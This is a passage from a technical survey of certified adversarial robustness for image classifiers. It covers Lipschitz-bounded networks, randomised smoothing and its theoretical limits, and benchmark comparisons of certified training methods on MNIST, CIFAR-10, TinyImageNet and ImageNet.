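The Lipschitz constant depends only on the weights, so it needs to be computed only once, and certifying each image then takes a single forward pass. GloRo certified the CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, while Wong and colleagues' method took 2,516 seconds. At an L2 radius of 36/255, GloRo reached 58.4% certified accuracy, compared with 51.3% for the best earlier method with a deterministic guarantee.

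A local Lipschitz constant, which covers only the ball around one input, is never larger than the global one, so it could certify more inputs. Leino and colleagues prove that global constants can, in principle, do just as well. If local constants certify a finite set of points for one function, another function exists whose global constant certifies all of them with the same labels. To construct it, they divide the input space into cells, one around each point, and let the output grow with the distance to the nearest boundary between differently labelled cells. This distance changes at a rate of at most 1 everywhere, so the local and global constants agree.

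Training is not guaranteed to find such a function. The CIFAR-10 network had a global Lipschitz bound of 15.8, while a search for steep places near the data found an average local constant of 3.7. The search gives only a lower limit on the local constant, so the actual gap may be smaller.

Certification is fast enough that a deployed system could check every input as it arrives. But a certified label can still be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that an attacker may have moved the image well into the wrong class before the system certifies it.

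### Residual networks with a tight bound

Depth usually helps ordinary networks but did not help networks with Lipschitz certificates. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) traces part of the problem to residual blocks, which compute x + g(x), where g is a small network. If g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound on the block's constant is 1 + K. This bound is tight only if x and g(x) change in the same direction, which is unlikely when they have many dimensions. For example, if g(x) = −0.5x, the block halves its input and has a constant of 0.5, but the bound is 1.5.

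Their LiResNet makes g a single convolution with no activation inside. The block x + Conv(x) is then equivalent to one convolution, so the power method can estimate its Lipschitz constant directly. Between blocks, the network uses MinMax units, which output the larger and smaller of two values. Unlike a ReLU, a MinMax unit discards nothing because it only reorders its inputs. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, going from 6 to 18 blocks raised LiResNet's certified accuracy from 65.5% to 66.6%. A conventional residual network stayed at about 60%, and a plain convolutional network failed to train at 18 blocks.

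Hu and colleagues also changed the loss. GloRo's extra class reflects only the strongest rival, and with many classes the strongest rival keeps changing. During the first 100 epochs on TinyImageNet, it changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Their loss, EMMA, raises all the rivals at once. If mᵢ is the margin over rival i and Kᵢ its Lipschitz constant, then

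EMMA loss = log(1 + Σᵢ exp(−(mᵢ − εᵢKᵢ)))

where εᵢ is the currently certified radius mᵢ/Kᵢ, limited to the range from 0 to ε. Training treats εᵢ as a constant when it computes the gradient. For a rival that already beats the correct class, εᵢ is zero and the loss is the ordinary one, so the network learns the right label before it learns to defend it.

On the small network with a target L2 radius of 2, the certified radius caps εᵢ at 1.25, so the adjusted margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. Using the full radius, as Lipschitz-margin training does, would give a margin of −1.5 and a loss of 1.70. In LiResNet, EMMA raised certified accuracy over an earlier GloRo loss by only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, but by 1.5 points on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

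As far as Hu and colleagues knew, their LiResNet was the first network with deterministic certificates on ImageNet. It had 45.6% standard accuracy and 35.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, and certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute. The approach did not carry over to transformers, because ordinary self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant and the Lipschitz-bounded versions they tried were not competitive.

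### Orthogonal layers and LipNeXt

The product of the layers' constants is exact only if the direction that one layer stretches most is also the direction that the next layer stretches most. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so a chain of orthogonal layers meets this condition and has a constant of exactly 1. The first layer of the small network is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, which is why the network's L2 product was exact.

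Gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal, so most methods train an unrestricted matrix and convert it to an orthogonal one at every step. If a matrix A is skew-symmetric, meaning that its transpose is −A, then the matrix exponential exp(A) and the Cayley transform (I − A)⁻¹(I + A) are both orthogonal. For a 2×2 matrix A with −t and t off the diagonal, they are rotations by t and 2 arctan t. SOC applies the exponential to convolutions, and Cayley applies the Cayley transform. LOT uses (AAᵀ)^(−1/2) A, which does not require A to be skew-symmetric. AOL only rescales the weights to keep the Lipschitz constant at or below 1, but its layers become nearly orthogonal during training.

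Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid the conversion by multiplying the current orthogonal matrix X by a small rotation:

new X = X exp(Δ)

where Δ is a skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient. The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal. Because large networks need small learning rates, Δ is small, and I + Δ + Δ²/2 is usually accurate enough for the exponential. For a rotation by 0.01 radians, this approximation lengthens vectors by about one part in a billion. Such errors accumulate, so training replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix once per epoch.

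LipNeXt also has no convolutions. The paper proves that a convolution on one channel, with images that wrap around at the edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image. Each LipNeXt block therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction, mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices, and takes the absolute value of some channels. None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs.

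The following CIFAR-10 results come from *LipNeXt*. The LiResNet results use a later training recipe, and BRONet is a convolutional network with another kind of orthogonal layer.

| Network | Parameters | Standard accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 36.0% |
| LOT | 18 million | 77.1% | 64.3% | 36.3% |
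| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |

AOL has the highest certified accuracy at the largest radius but the lowest standard accuracy. The larger LipNeXt has higher certified accuracy than the smaller one at 36/255 but lower at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute such drops to overfitting on a small data set and add images from a diffusion model to the training data. With these images, a network with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% standard accuracy, 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

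On ImageNet, LipNeXt trained a separate network for each of the two radii.

| Network | Parameters | Standard, 36/255 | Certified, 36/255 | Standard, 1 | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | not given | not given |
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | not given | not given |
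| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

(The original LiResNet paper reports 86 million parameters for its network.) At the smaller radius, the largest LipNeXt certifies only half a percentage point more than BRONet trained with generated images, although it has more than twenty times as many parameters. LipNeXt was trained without generated images, so the comparison understates how well its architecture performs. Doubling its size from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy by only 0.9 points at 36/255 and 1.3 points at radius 1. In tests on 400 of the 1,000 classes, quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but adding layers beyond 64 did not help.

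### Networks built for L-infinity balls

For L-infinity balls, the product of constants is loose even for very simple functions. Written with ReLUs as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), the absolute value has a product of 2, although its true constant is 1. L-infinity-distance networks, which Bohang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021, replace the weighted sum and the activation with a single operation:

output = max over j of |zⱼ − wⱼ|, plus a bias

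Each unit computes the L-infinity distance between its inputs and its weights, plus a bias. By the triangle inequality, its output changes by at most ε if no input changes by more than ε. The same holds for every later layer, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the L-infinity norm, whatever the network's depth. The gap between two scores can shrink by at most 2ε, so a margin above 2ε certifies the prediction. With one input and a weight and bias of zero, a unit computes the absolute value. With two pixel values as inputs, weights of −1 and a bias of −1, it computes the larger value.

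Training is difficult because the maximum passes the gradient to only one input at a time. Bohang Zhang and colleagues start with a smoother Lp norm in place of the maximum and raise p during training until the two are nearly equal.

SortNet, which Bohang Zhang, Jiang, He and Wang introduced in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), uses the other inputs too. Each unit sorts the values |zⱼ − wⱼ| from largest to smallest and takes their weighted sum, using fixed weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. If each value changes by at most ε, the k-th largest also changes by at most ε, so the Lipschitz constant is still at most 1. SortNet gives the k-th largest value the weight (1 − ρ)ρᵏ⁻¹, with ρ between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5 and values of 3, 2 and 1, the unit outputs 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 2.125.

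This choice of weights makes sorting unnecessary during training. Training can instead set each value to zero with probability ρ and take the maximum of the rest. The k-th largest value is the maximum exactly when it is kept and all larger ones are set to zero, which has probability (1 − ρ)ρᵏ⁻¹, so the average result is the weighted sum. The same paper proves that networks of norm-bounded linear layers and ordinary activations have limited expressive power even with two inputs, whereas units based on sorting or maxima do not have this limit.

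### The smoothed classifier

Randomised smoothing puts no constraint on the network at all. It takes any classifier f and defines a new one:

g(x) = the class that f is most likely to return for x + η

where η is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed this as a provable defence, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that it can guarantee.

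Suppose that f returns class A for noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B. An attacker who moves x by a distance r also moves the centre of the noise by r. The worst case is the classifier, among all those consistent with p_A, whose probability of returning A falls the most. The move changes the likelihood of each noisy image by a factor that depends only on the image's position along the direction of the move, and increases with it. The worst classifier therefore returns another class for the images furthest along that direction, so it is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to the move.

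Along one direction the noise is an ordinary bell curve. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The worst boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) beyond x, and after the move the probability of A is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

By the same argument, a rival's probability rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Class A stays ahead as long as r is less than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

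With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the inverse normal CDF values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.64. If the input moves by 0.3, class A still has a probability of at least 0.75, but at 0.64 the probability may be down to 0.5.

The result is also a Lipschitz certificate. As Cohen and colleagues note, later work proved that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The difference Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) is then a margin with a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/σ, and dividing the margin by 2/σ gives R. The smoothness comes from the noise, so f can be arbitrarily large and irregular.

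### Estimating the probabilities

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They draw 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the top class, then another 100,000 to find a lower limit on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. They set p_B to 1 − p_A. The chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1% for each image. To establish p_A ≥ 0.9, about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies must be assigned the guessed class.

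The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Certifying a larger radius requires more noise or many more samples.

On one graphics processor, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds and an ImageNet image 110 seconds. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about two months, so Cohen and colleagues used 500 of them. A prediction without a certificate needs only about 100 noisy copies of the image, which takes 0.15 seconds. With 100 copies, the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close, and with 10,000 it abstained on 1%. Certificates still typically take tens or hundreds of thousands of copies, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025). *Laplace-Bridged Randomized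 Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) attempts to speed up certification.

Hu, Zou and colleagues object that even a false-certificate rate of 0.1% may be unacceptable in security or finance. They also say that the number of samples grows exponentially as this rate falls, but this is too pessimistic. When every noisy copy receives the same label, doubling the number of samples lowers the rate from 0.1% to 0.0001% at the same radius. The computation needed for each image remains the larger obstacle.

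### Training a network to classify noisy images

The formula for R holds for any f, but it gives useful radii only if f classifies noisy images well. Ordinary networks don't, because they never see such images during training, so Cohen and colleagues add fresh noise with the same σ to every training image and otherwise train as usual. The results below are for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each L2 radius.

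| Radius | Noise σ | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

At radius 1, this 2019 network certifies 37% of images, while the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. LipNeXt's guarantee, unlike smoothing's, has no chance of error from sampling. On MNIST at an L2 radius of 1.58, however, Leino and colleagues reported higher certified accuracy for GloRo (62.8%) than for smoothing (59.1%).

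More noise extends the radius but destroys more of the image, so no single σ suits every input. Choosing σ separately for each image can invalidate the certificate, because the proof assumes the same σ at x and at the attacked image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) is among recent papers that look for valid ways to avoid a global noise level.

Noise training prepares f for random changes, but the attacker chooses the centre of the noise. Salman, Li and colleagues (2019) applied robust optimisation to this problem in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. Their method, SmoothAdv, minimises

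max { −log(average over η of p_y(x + δ + η)) : ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε }

where p_y is the probability that the network gives the correct class. An attack looks for one δ that does the most damage across several noisy copies, and the network then trains on those copies.

The logarithm is taken after averaging the probabilities because the attack targets the smoothed classifier. If the network gives the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on two noisy copies, the smoothed probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Averaging the two copies' losses instead would give 1.204, and an attack on that average would concentrate on the copies where the network is already badly wrong. The certificate comes from sampling after training, because the training loss, as in ordinary adversarial training, gives no guarantee of robustness. Training takes much longer than with plain noise because every attack step needs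 several noisy copies.

Another approach removes the noise before classification. The formula for R holds for any f, so f can be a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a pretrained diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise. At each noise level, the model takes an image of the form √a × x + √(1 − a) × η, where η is noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying the noisy image from smoothing by √a gives this form if a = 1/(1 + σ²), with σ measured on the model's pixel scale. The model then estimates the clean image in a single step.

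With a strong pretrained classifier and no further training, this reached 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, compared with 49% for noise training in 2019. The gain comes largely from the classifier, which no longer has to give up accuracy to tolerate noise. But denoised images differ slightly from the images the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses this mismatch.

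### Noise and L-infinity balls

Smoothing with normal noise certifies an L2 ball of radius R. Cohen and colleagues prove that p_A and p_B alone cannot certify any change longer than R, because some classifier with the same probabilities would give the changed input a different smoothed label. The corners of an L-infinity ball of radius ε are at an L2 distance of ε√d from its center, so the largest L-infinity radius that these probabilities can certify is R/√d. For a radius of 8/255, R must be at least 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet, where d is 150,528 for a standard input. Because 100,000 samples limit R to 3.8σ, ImageNet would need noise with a standard deviation of at least 3.2, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

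Cohen and colleagues hoped that other kinds of noise might work for other balls. Three papers from 2020 showed that none can remove the dependence on d. Kumar, Levine and colleagues proved that, for a large class of noise with independent coordinates, the largest certifiable L-infinity radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. Yang, Duan and colleagues reached a similar limit for any method that uses only how often each label occurs under noise. Blum, Dick and colleagues proved that nearly every pixel needs noise proportional in size to ε√d.

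A short calculation shows where √d comes from. Let the noise η have mean zero and a typical (root-mean-square) size of τ per pixel, and let s be a list of d signs, each 1 or −1. The variance of Σⱼ sⱼηⱼ, averaged over all choices of signs, is τ²d, so for at least one choice the standard deviation is at most τ√d. With that choice, an attacker who adds εsⱼ to each pixel xⱼ raises Σⱼ sⱼxⱼ by εd. The attack's effect on the sum therefore grows like d, while the noise in it grows no faster than √d.

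A linear classifier could return A until this sum has risen by εd/2. By Chebyshev's inequality, the noise shifts the sum by this much with a probability of at most 4τ²/(ε²d). If this bound is 0.1 or less, the classifier returns A with a probability of at least 0.9 at x and at most 0.1 at the attacked image. Whatever the noise distribution, a p_A of 0.9 can therefore certify the L-infinity ball only if τ is larger than about 0.16 ε√d. For ε = 8/255, this minimum is 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on ImageNet, and the ImageNet value is nearly twice the distance from black to white.

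For images, d depends partly on resolution. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger version of the same picture can tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information and averaging them reduces the noise. If each side becomes four times as long, averaging blocks of sixteen pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ can be about four times as large. Since √d also grows by a factor of four, the certifiable L-infinity radius stays about the same. The theorems thus don't imply that higher-resolution copies of a picture are harder to certify, but the radius remains small at any resolution.

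Other methods get around the theorems by dropping one of their assumptions. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also measures the probability of the top class under a second noise distribution. This rules out some of the worst-case classifiers, and under assumptions about f the certified L2 radius can grow like √d, which would cancel the loss. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) first projects each image onto a smaller number of directions in which the data vary. Changes in all other directions then have no effect, and the noise has to cover fewer dimensions. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu and colleagues, 2024) makes a first pass over a noisy image to decide which pixels matter, masks the rest, and makes a second pass, with a proof that covers both steps together.

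## What has been certified on image benchmarks

Randomised smoothing certifies L2 balls well, but deterministic methods do better on L-infinity balls. *CTBENCH* compares the two approaches on CIFAR-10, using published figures for adaptive randomised smoothing. With the best noise level for each radius, smoothing certified 51.98% of images at radius 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255. Networks trained with MTL-IBP, which averages an attack loss and an interval loss, reached 64.41% and 35.41% at the same radii.

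Most papers on deterministic training report the same five settings: MNIST at radius 0.1 and 0.3, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255, and TinyImageNet at 1/255. Most also use the same seven-layer convolutional network, labeled "ReLU" in the table. The table gives the strongest results for the main methods as of 2026. The SortNet and CC-Dist rows contain published results that Melis and colleagues list next to their own.

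| Data set and radius | Method | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | intervals | ReLU | 98.87% | 98.26% | *CTBENCH* |
| MNIST, 0.1 | TAPS | ReLU | 99.16% | 98.52% | *CTBENCH* |
| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT | ReLU | 99.25% | 98.53% | Melis and colleagues |
| MNIST, 0.1 | SortNet | 1-Lipschitz | 99.01% | 98.14% | Melis and colleagues |
| MNIST, 0.3 | intervals | ReLU | 98.52% | 94.00% | Kaulen and colleagues |
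| MNIST, 0.3 | TAPS | ReLU | 98.56% | 93.95% | *CTBENCH* |
| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT | ReLU | 98.85% | 93.98% | Melis and colleagues |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SortNet | 1-Lipschitz | 98.46% | 93.40% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | intervals | ReLU | 69.18% | 55.99% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | ReLU | 81.96% | 64.11% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | ReLU | 79.10% | 64.61% | Kaulen and colleagues |
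| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | ReLU | 81.55% | 64.60% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | ReLU | 79.21% | 65.08% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SortNet | 1-Lipschitz | 67.72% | 56.94% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | intervals | ReLU | 50.98% | 35.35% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | ReLU | 54.93% | 34.96% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | ReLU | 51.87% | 35.74% | Kaulen and colleagues |
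| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | ReLU | 55.13% | 35.52% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | ReLU | 53.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 1-Lipschitz | 54.84% | 40.39% | Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | intervals | ReLU | 31.92% | 21.82% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | ReLU | 40.61% | 28.86% | Kaulen and colleagues |
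| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | ReLU | 39.75% | 30.67% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | ReLU | 43.78% | 27.88% | Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | ReLU | 40.06% | 28.19% | Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SortNet | 1-Lipschitz | 25.69% | 18.18% | Melis and colleagues |

Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point in this table mean little, because the research groups used different verifiers and time limits, and a test set is only a sample. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) defines robust accuracy over the whole distribution of images, but researchers can only estimate it from a finite test set. With 10,000 test images and a certified accuracy near 35% or 65%, the standard error is about 0.48 percentage points.

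Comparisons between networks on the same test images are more precise than that, because the networks tend to fail on the same images. *CTBENCH* counts how many of six certified networks have a certificate for each MNIST test image at radius 0.3. All six have one for 9,180 of the 10,000 images, and none has one for 452. If the networks failed independently, all six would have a certificate for only about 6,816 images, and practically every image would have at least one. Some digits therefore seem to be hard for every current method.

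### Retraining the older methods on equal terms

Papers proposing new methods often copied the figures for older methods from earlier papers, which had used other verifiers and time limits. For *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev retrained six methods in a single code base, with the same network, training schedule and verifier for all six in each setting. They tried several values for each method's own settings and for the penalty on weight size, and in some cases also for the training radius and the weight on the ordinary loss. They tuned for the highest certified accuracy and treated any gain in standard accuracy as a bonus.

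*CTBENCH* also identifies errors in earlier code. In batch normalisation, some programs used one mean and variance for the ordinary loss and another for the robust loss. The two losses then effectively came from slightly different networks, which prevented training on a mixture of them. *CTBENCH* sets the mean and variance once per batch. The published settings often led to overfitting, so *CTBENCH* strengthens the penalty on weight size until training and validation accuracy roughly match.

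The table below shows certified accuracy before and after this work for interval training and for the best method that combines adversarial attacks with interval bounds.

| Data set and radius | Intervals, earlier papers | Intervals, *CTBENCH* | Best mixture, earlier papers | Best mixture, *CTBENCH* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95% | 98.26% | 98.39% | 98.52% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10% | 93.80% | 93.62% | 93.95% |
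| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85% | 55.99% | 63.24% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97% | 35.28% | 35.44% | 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87% | 19.82% | 26.09% | 27.73% |

At the two larger radii, the newer methods lost most of their lead, which shrank from 0.52 to 0.15 percentage points on MNIST at 0.3 and from 0.47 to 0.13 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At the smaller radii on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, the mixtures stayed about eight points ahead, but not every mixture did equally well. On TinyImageNet, CROWN-IBP rose from 17.93% to 22.14% and overtook SABR, a newer method, which reached 20.96%.

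Most of the gain for interval training on MNIST at radius 0.3 came from tuning. The new code reached 93.18% with the published settings, close to the earlier 93.10%, and tuning raised this to 93.80%. Mao, Balauca and Vechev warn that the effects of the code changes and the tuning cannot be separated completely, because the corrected code allows settings that the old code did not. The comparison also slightly understates the gains in *CTBENCH*, which used one random seed throughout, while earlier papers reported the best of three runs.

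### Comparing whole trade-off fronts

Choosing one network per method can still mislead, because a method tuned only for certified accuracy may give up more standard accuracy than it has to. Kaulen and colleagues therefore searched for each method's whole Pareto front between the two accuracies.

For each method and benchmark, they ran three searches of 100 trials, training 300 networks. Each search starts with ten random choices of settings. A statistical model then predicts both accuracies for untried settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The search picks the settings that should most enlarge the area under the front, trains a network with them, and updates the model with the result. The settings include the learning rate, the lengths of the warm-up and ramp-up, the training radius, the strength of the attack and the weight on the intervals.

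On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the older CROWN-IBP gained the most. *CTBENCH* had reported 67.60% standard and 57.11% certified accuracy for it, while the new search found a network with 76.33% and 60.94%. SABR rose from 77.86% and 63.61% to 81.96% and 64.11%. Interval training kept the same certified accuracy, 55.99%, with slightly higher standard accuracy. CROWN-IBP's tighter bound thus adds about five points of certified accuracy over plain intervals at this radius. It adds none at 8/255, where CROWN-IBP reached at most 34.78%, compared with 35.35% for intervals, and its best network used intervals alone by the end of training.

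Kaulen and colleagues trace many of the gains to settings that recent work had fixed or dropped. Gowal and colleagues had moved gradually from the ordinary loss to the interval bound, but later researchers trained on the bound without this transition. The new search brought back the ordinary loss with a large weight. For the interval-trained network with 35.35% certified accuracy at 8/255, the ordinary loss had 71% of the weight at the start of the ramp-up and about 46% at the end. This was offset by training on a ball almost 1.5 times as large as the one used in testing.

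No method is best in every setting. At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, SABR gives the highest standard accuracies and MTL-IBP the highest certified ones. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front, and the older two do best when standard accuracy matters more. On MNIST at 0.3, the methods' results are so close that Kaulen and colleagues suspect interval-based training has reached its limit on this benchmark.

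The fronts may still miss good networks, because the search scores candidates with incomplete verifiers and runs a complete verifier only on the finalists. At 8/255, incomplete and complete verifiers rank the finalists almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 1. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the correlation is only 0.33, so the search may have discarded some networks that a complete verifier would have ranked highly.

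The computation required is another obstacle. The search for MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet took about 1,577 hours, and verifying its front took another 208. Kaulen and colleagues concede that such demands could restrict this research to groups with large computing facilities.

### Tuning on the test images

The common practice of tuning on the test set inflates results because the highest score among many networks is partly luck. Suppose ten equally good networks have test scores that vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. On average, the best of the ten then scores about 0.46 points too high. The four methods with certified accuracies above 35% in the table's ReLU rows at 8/255 span a range only slightly larger than this.

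Kaulen and colleagues followed the common practice of tuning on the test set for their main results, to allow comparison with earlier papers, but they call the practice clearly problematic. They repeated the searches on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. At 2/255, the resulting fronts were worse than the test-tuned ones for all four methods, and at 8/255, worse almost everywhere. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods work on new images.

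If the networks trained only on the remaining 40,000 images, part of the drop may come from having less data rather than from less favourable tuning. The experiment therefore does not isolate the inflation, although the drop is in the expected direction.

A lucky random seed can also put a configuration on the Pareto front, because the search trains each configuration only once. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the chosen configurations with three seeds, some were worse than others on both accuracies. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.5 points, and they count only larger differences from earlier results as significant.

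### The newest claims against the retuned baselines

Melis and colleagues report that their distillation method, AD-CERT, has the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network in all five settings. They compared it mainly with *CTBENCH*. Their claim holds only partly against the fronts of Kaulen and colleagues, which appeared at about the same time.

On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT certifies 28.19% of the images, while the retuned MTL-IBP certifies 30.67% with nearly the same standard accuracy. The retuned SABR is ahead of AD-CERT on both measures, with 40.61% standard accuracy and 28.86% certified accuracy.

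The reason is probably the weight on the intervals. The lowest value *CTBENCH* tried for MTL-IBP on this data set was 0.01, but the best networks of Kaulen and colleagues used about 0.001, the bottom of their search range. A smaller weight might do better still. They also trained on a ball about 1.3 times as large as the test ball and let the attack move more than twice as far.

On MNIST at 0.3, retuned interval training reaches 94.00% certified accuracy and AD-CERT 93.98%, a difference of two images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT leads the retuned MTL-IBP by 0.10 points, or ten images. At 2/255 its lead is 0.47 points, still within the range that Kaulen and colleagues attribute to random seeds. A seven-layer network from the 2026 verification competition reaches 66.04% at this radius, higher than any network in the table.

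Distillation seems to help standard accuracy. On TinyImageNet, CC-Dist reaches 43.78% standard accuracy, more than any network that Kaulen and colleagues report from their fronts. Its certified accuracy of 27.88% is close to AD-CERT's. At 2/255, its standard accuracy is more than two points higher than the retuned MTL-IBP's, and its certified accuracy is practically the same. A fair test of distillation would give CC-Dist and AD-CERT the same 300 trials as the older methods.

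### The plateau at 8/255

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 has barely improved for ReLU networks in five years. Shi and colleagues reached 34.97% with interval training in 2021, and AD-CERT reached 35.84% in 2026. Distillation, smaller boxes and mixed losses have together added less than one percentage point, and some of that may come from tuning on the test set.

For every certified method in *CTBENCH*, certified accuracy at this radius is within 0.8 points of accuracy under attack, so better verification would not help the other methods much more than it would help AD-CERT.

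SortNet, whose units sort their inputs and have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, certifies 40.39% of the images. It also labels 54.84% of the unchanged images correctly, more than AD-CERT does. The 35% plateau is therefore a limit of ReLU networks trained with intervals, not of the task. At 2/255, however, SortNet certifies about as many images as plain interval training, and on TinyImageNet it certifies fewer.

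The measurements in *CTBENCH* suggest that the plateau occurs partly because interval training tends to switch units off. On MNIST, the better certified methods keep more units active when the radius grows. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, none of them does this, but adversarial training does. SortNet avoids this problem because its guarantee comes from the design of its units, so training has no intervals to tighten. No experiment has yet isolated this effect, so the explanation is tentative.

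### The price in standard accuracy

For each setting in the first table, the next table compares the network with the highest certified accuracy with two networks that have no certificates, one trained ordinarily and one trained adversarially with EDAC. The figures for these two come from *CTBENCH* and are for the seven-layer network.

| Data set and radius | Ordinary training, standard | Adversarial training, standard | Adversarial training, under attack | Certified network, standard | Certified network, certified |
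|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.58% | 98.95% | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.51% | 95.02% | 98.52% | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 89.18% | 72.42% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.95% | 42.48% | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.79% | 33.16% | 39.75% | 30.67% |

On MNIST, certified training barely lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the certified network mislabels 45% of unchanged photographs, compared with 9% for the ordinary one. Adversarial training accounts for about 12 points of this increase, and making the robustness provable adds another 24. At 2/255, the two steps add 2 and 10 points. Most of the lost accuracy therefore comes from making robustness provable, if accuracy under attack is a fair measure of the robustness that adversarial training achieves.

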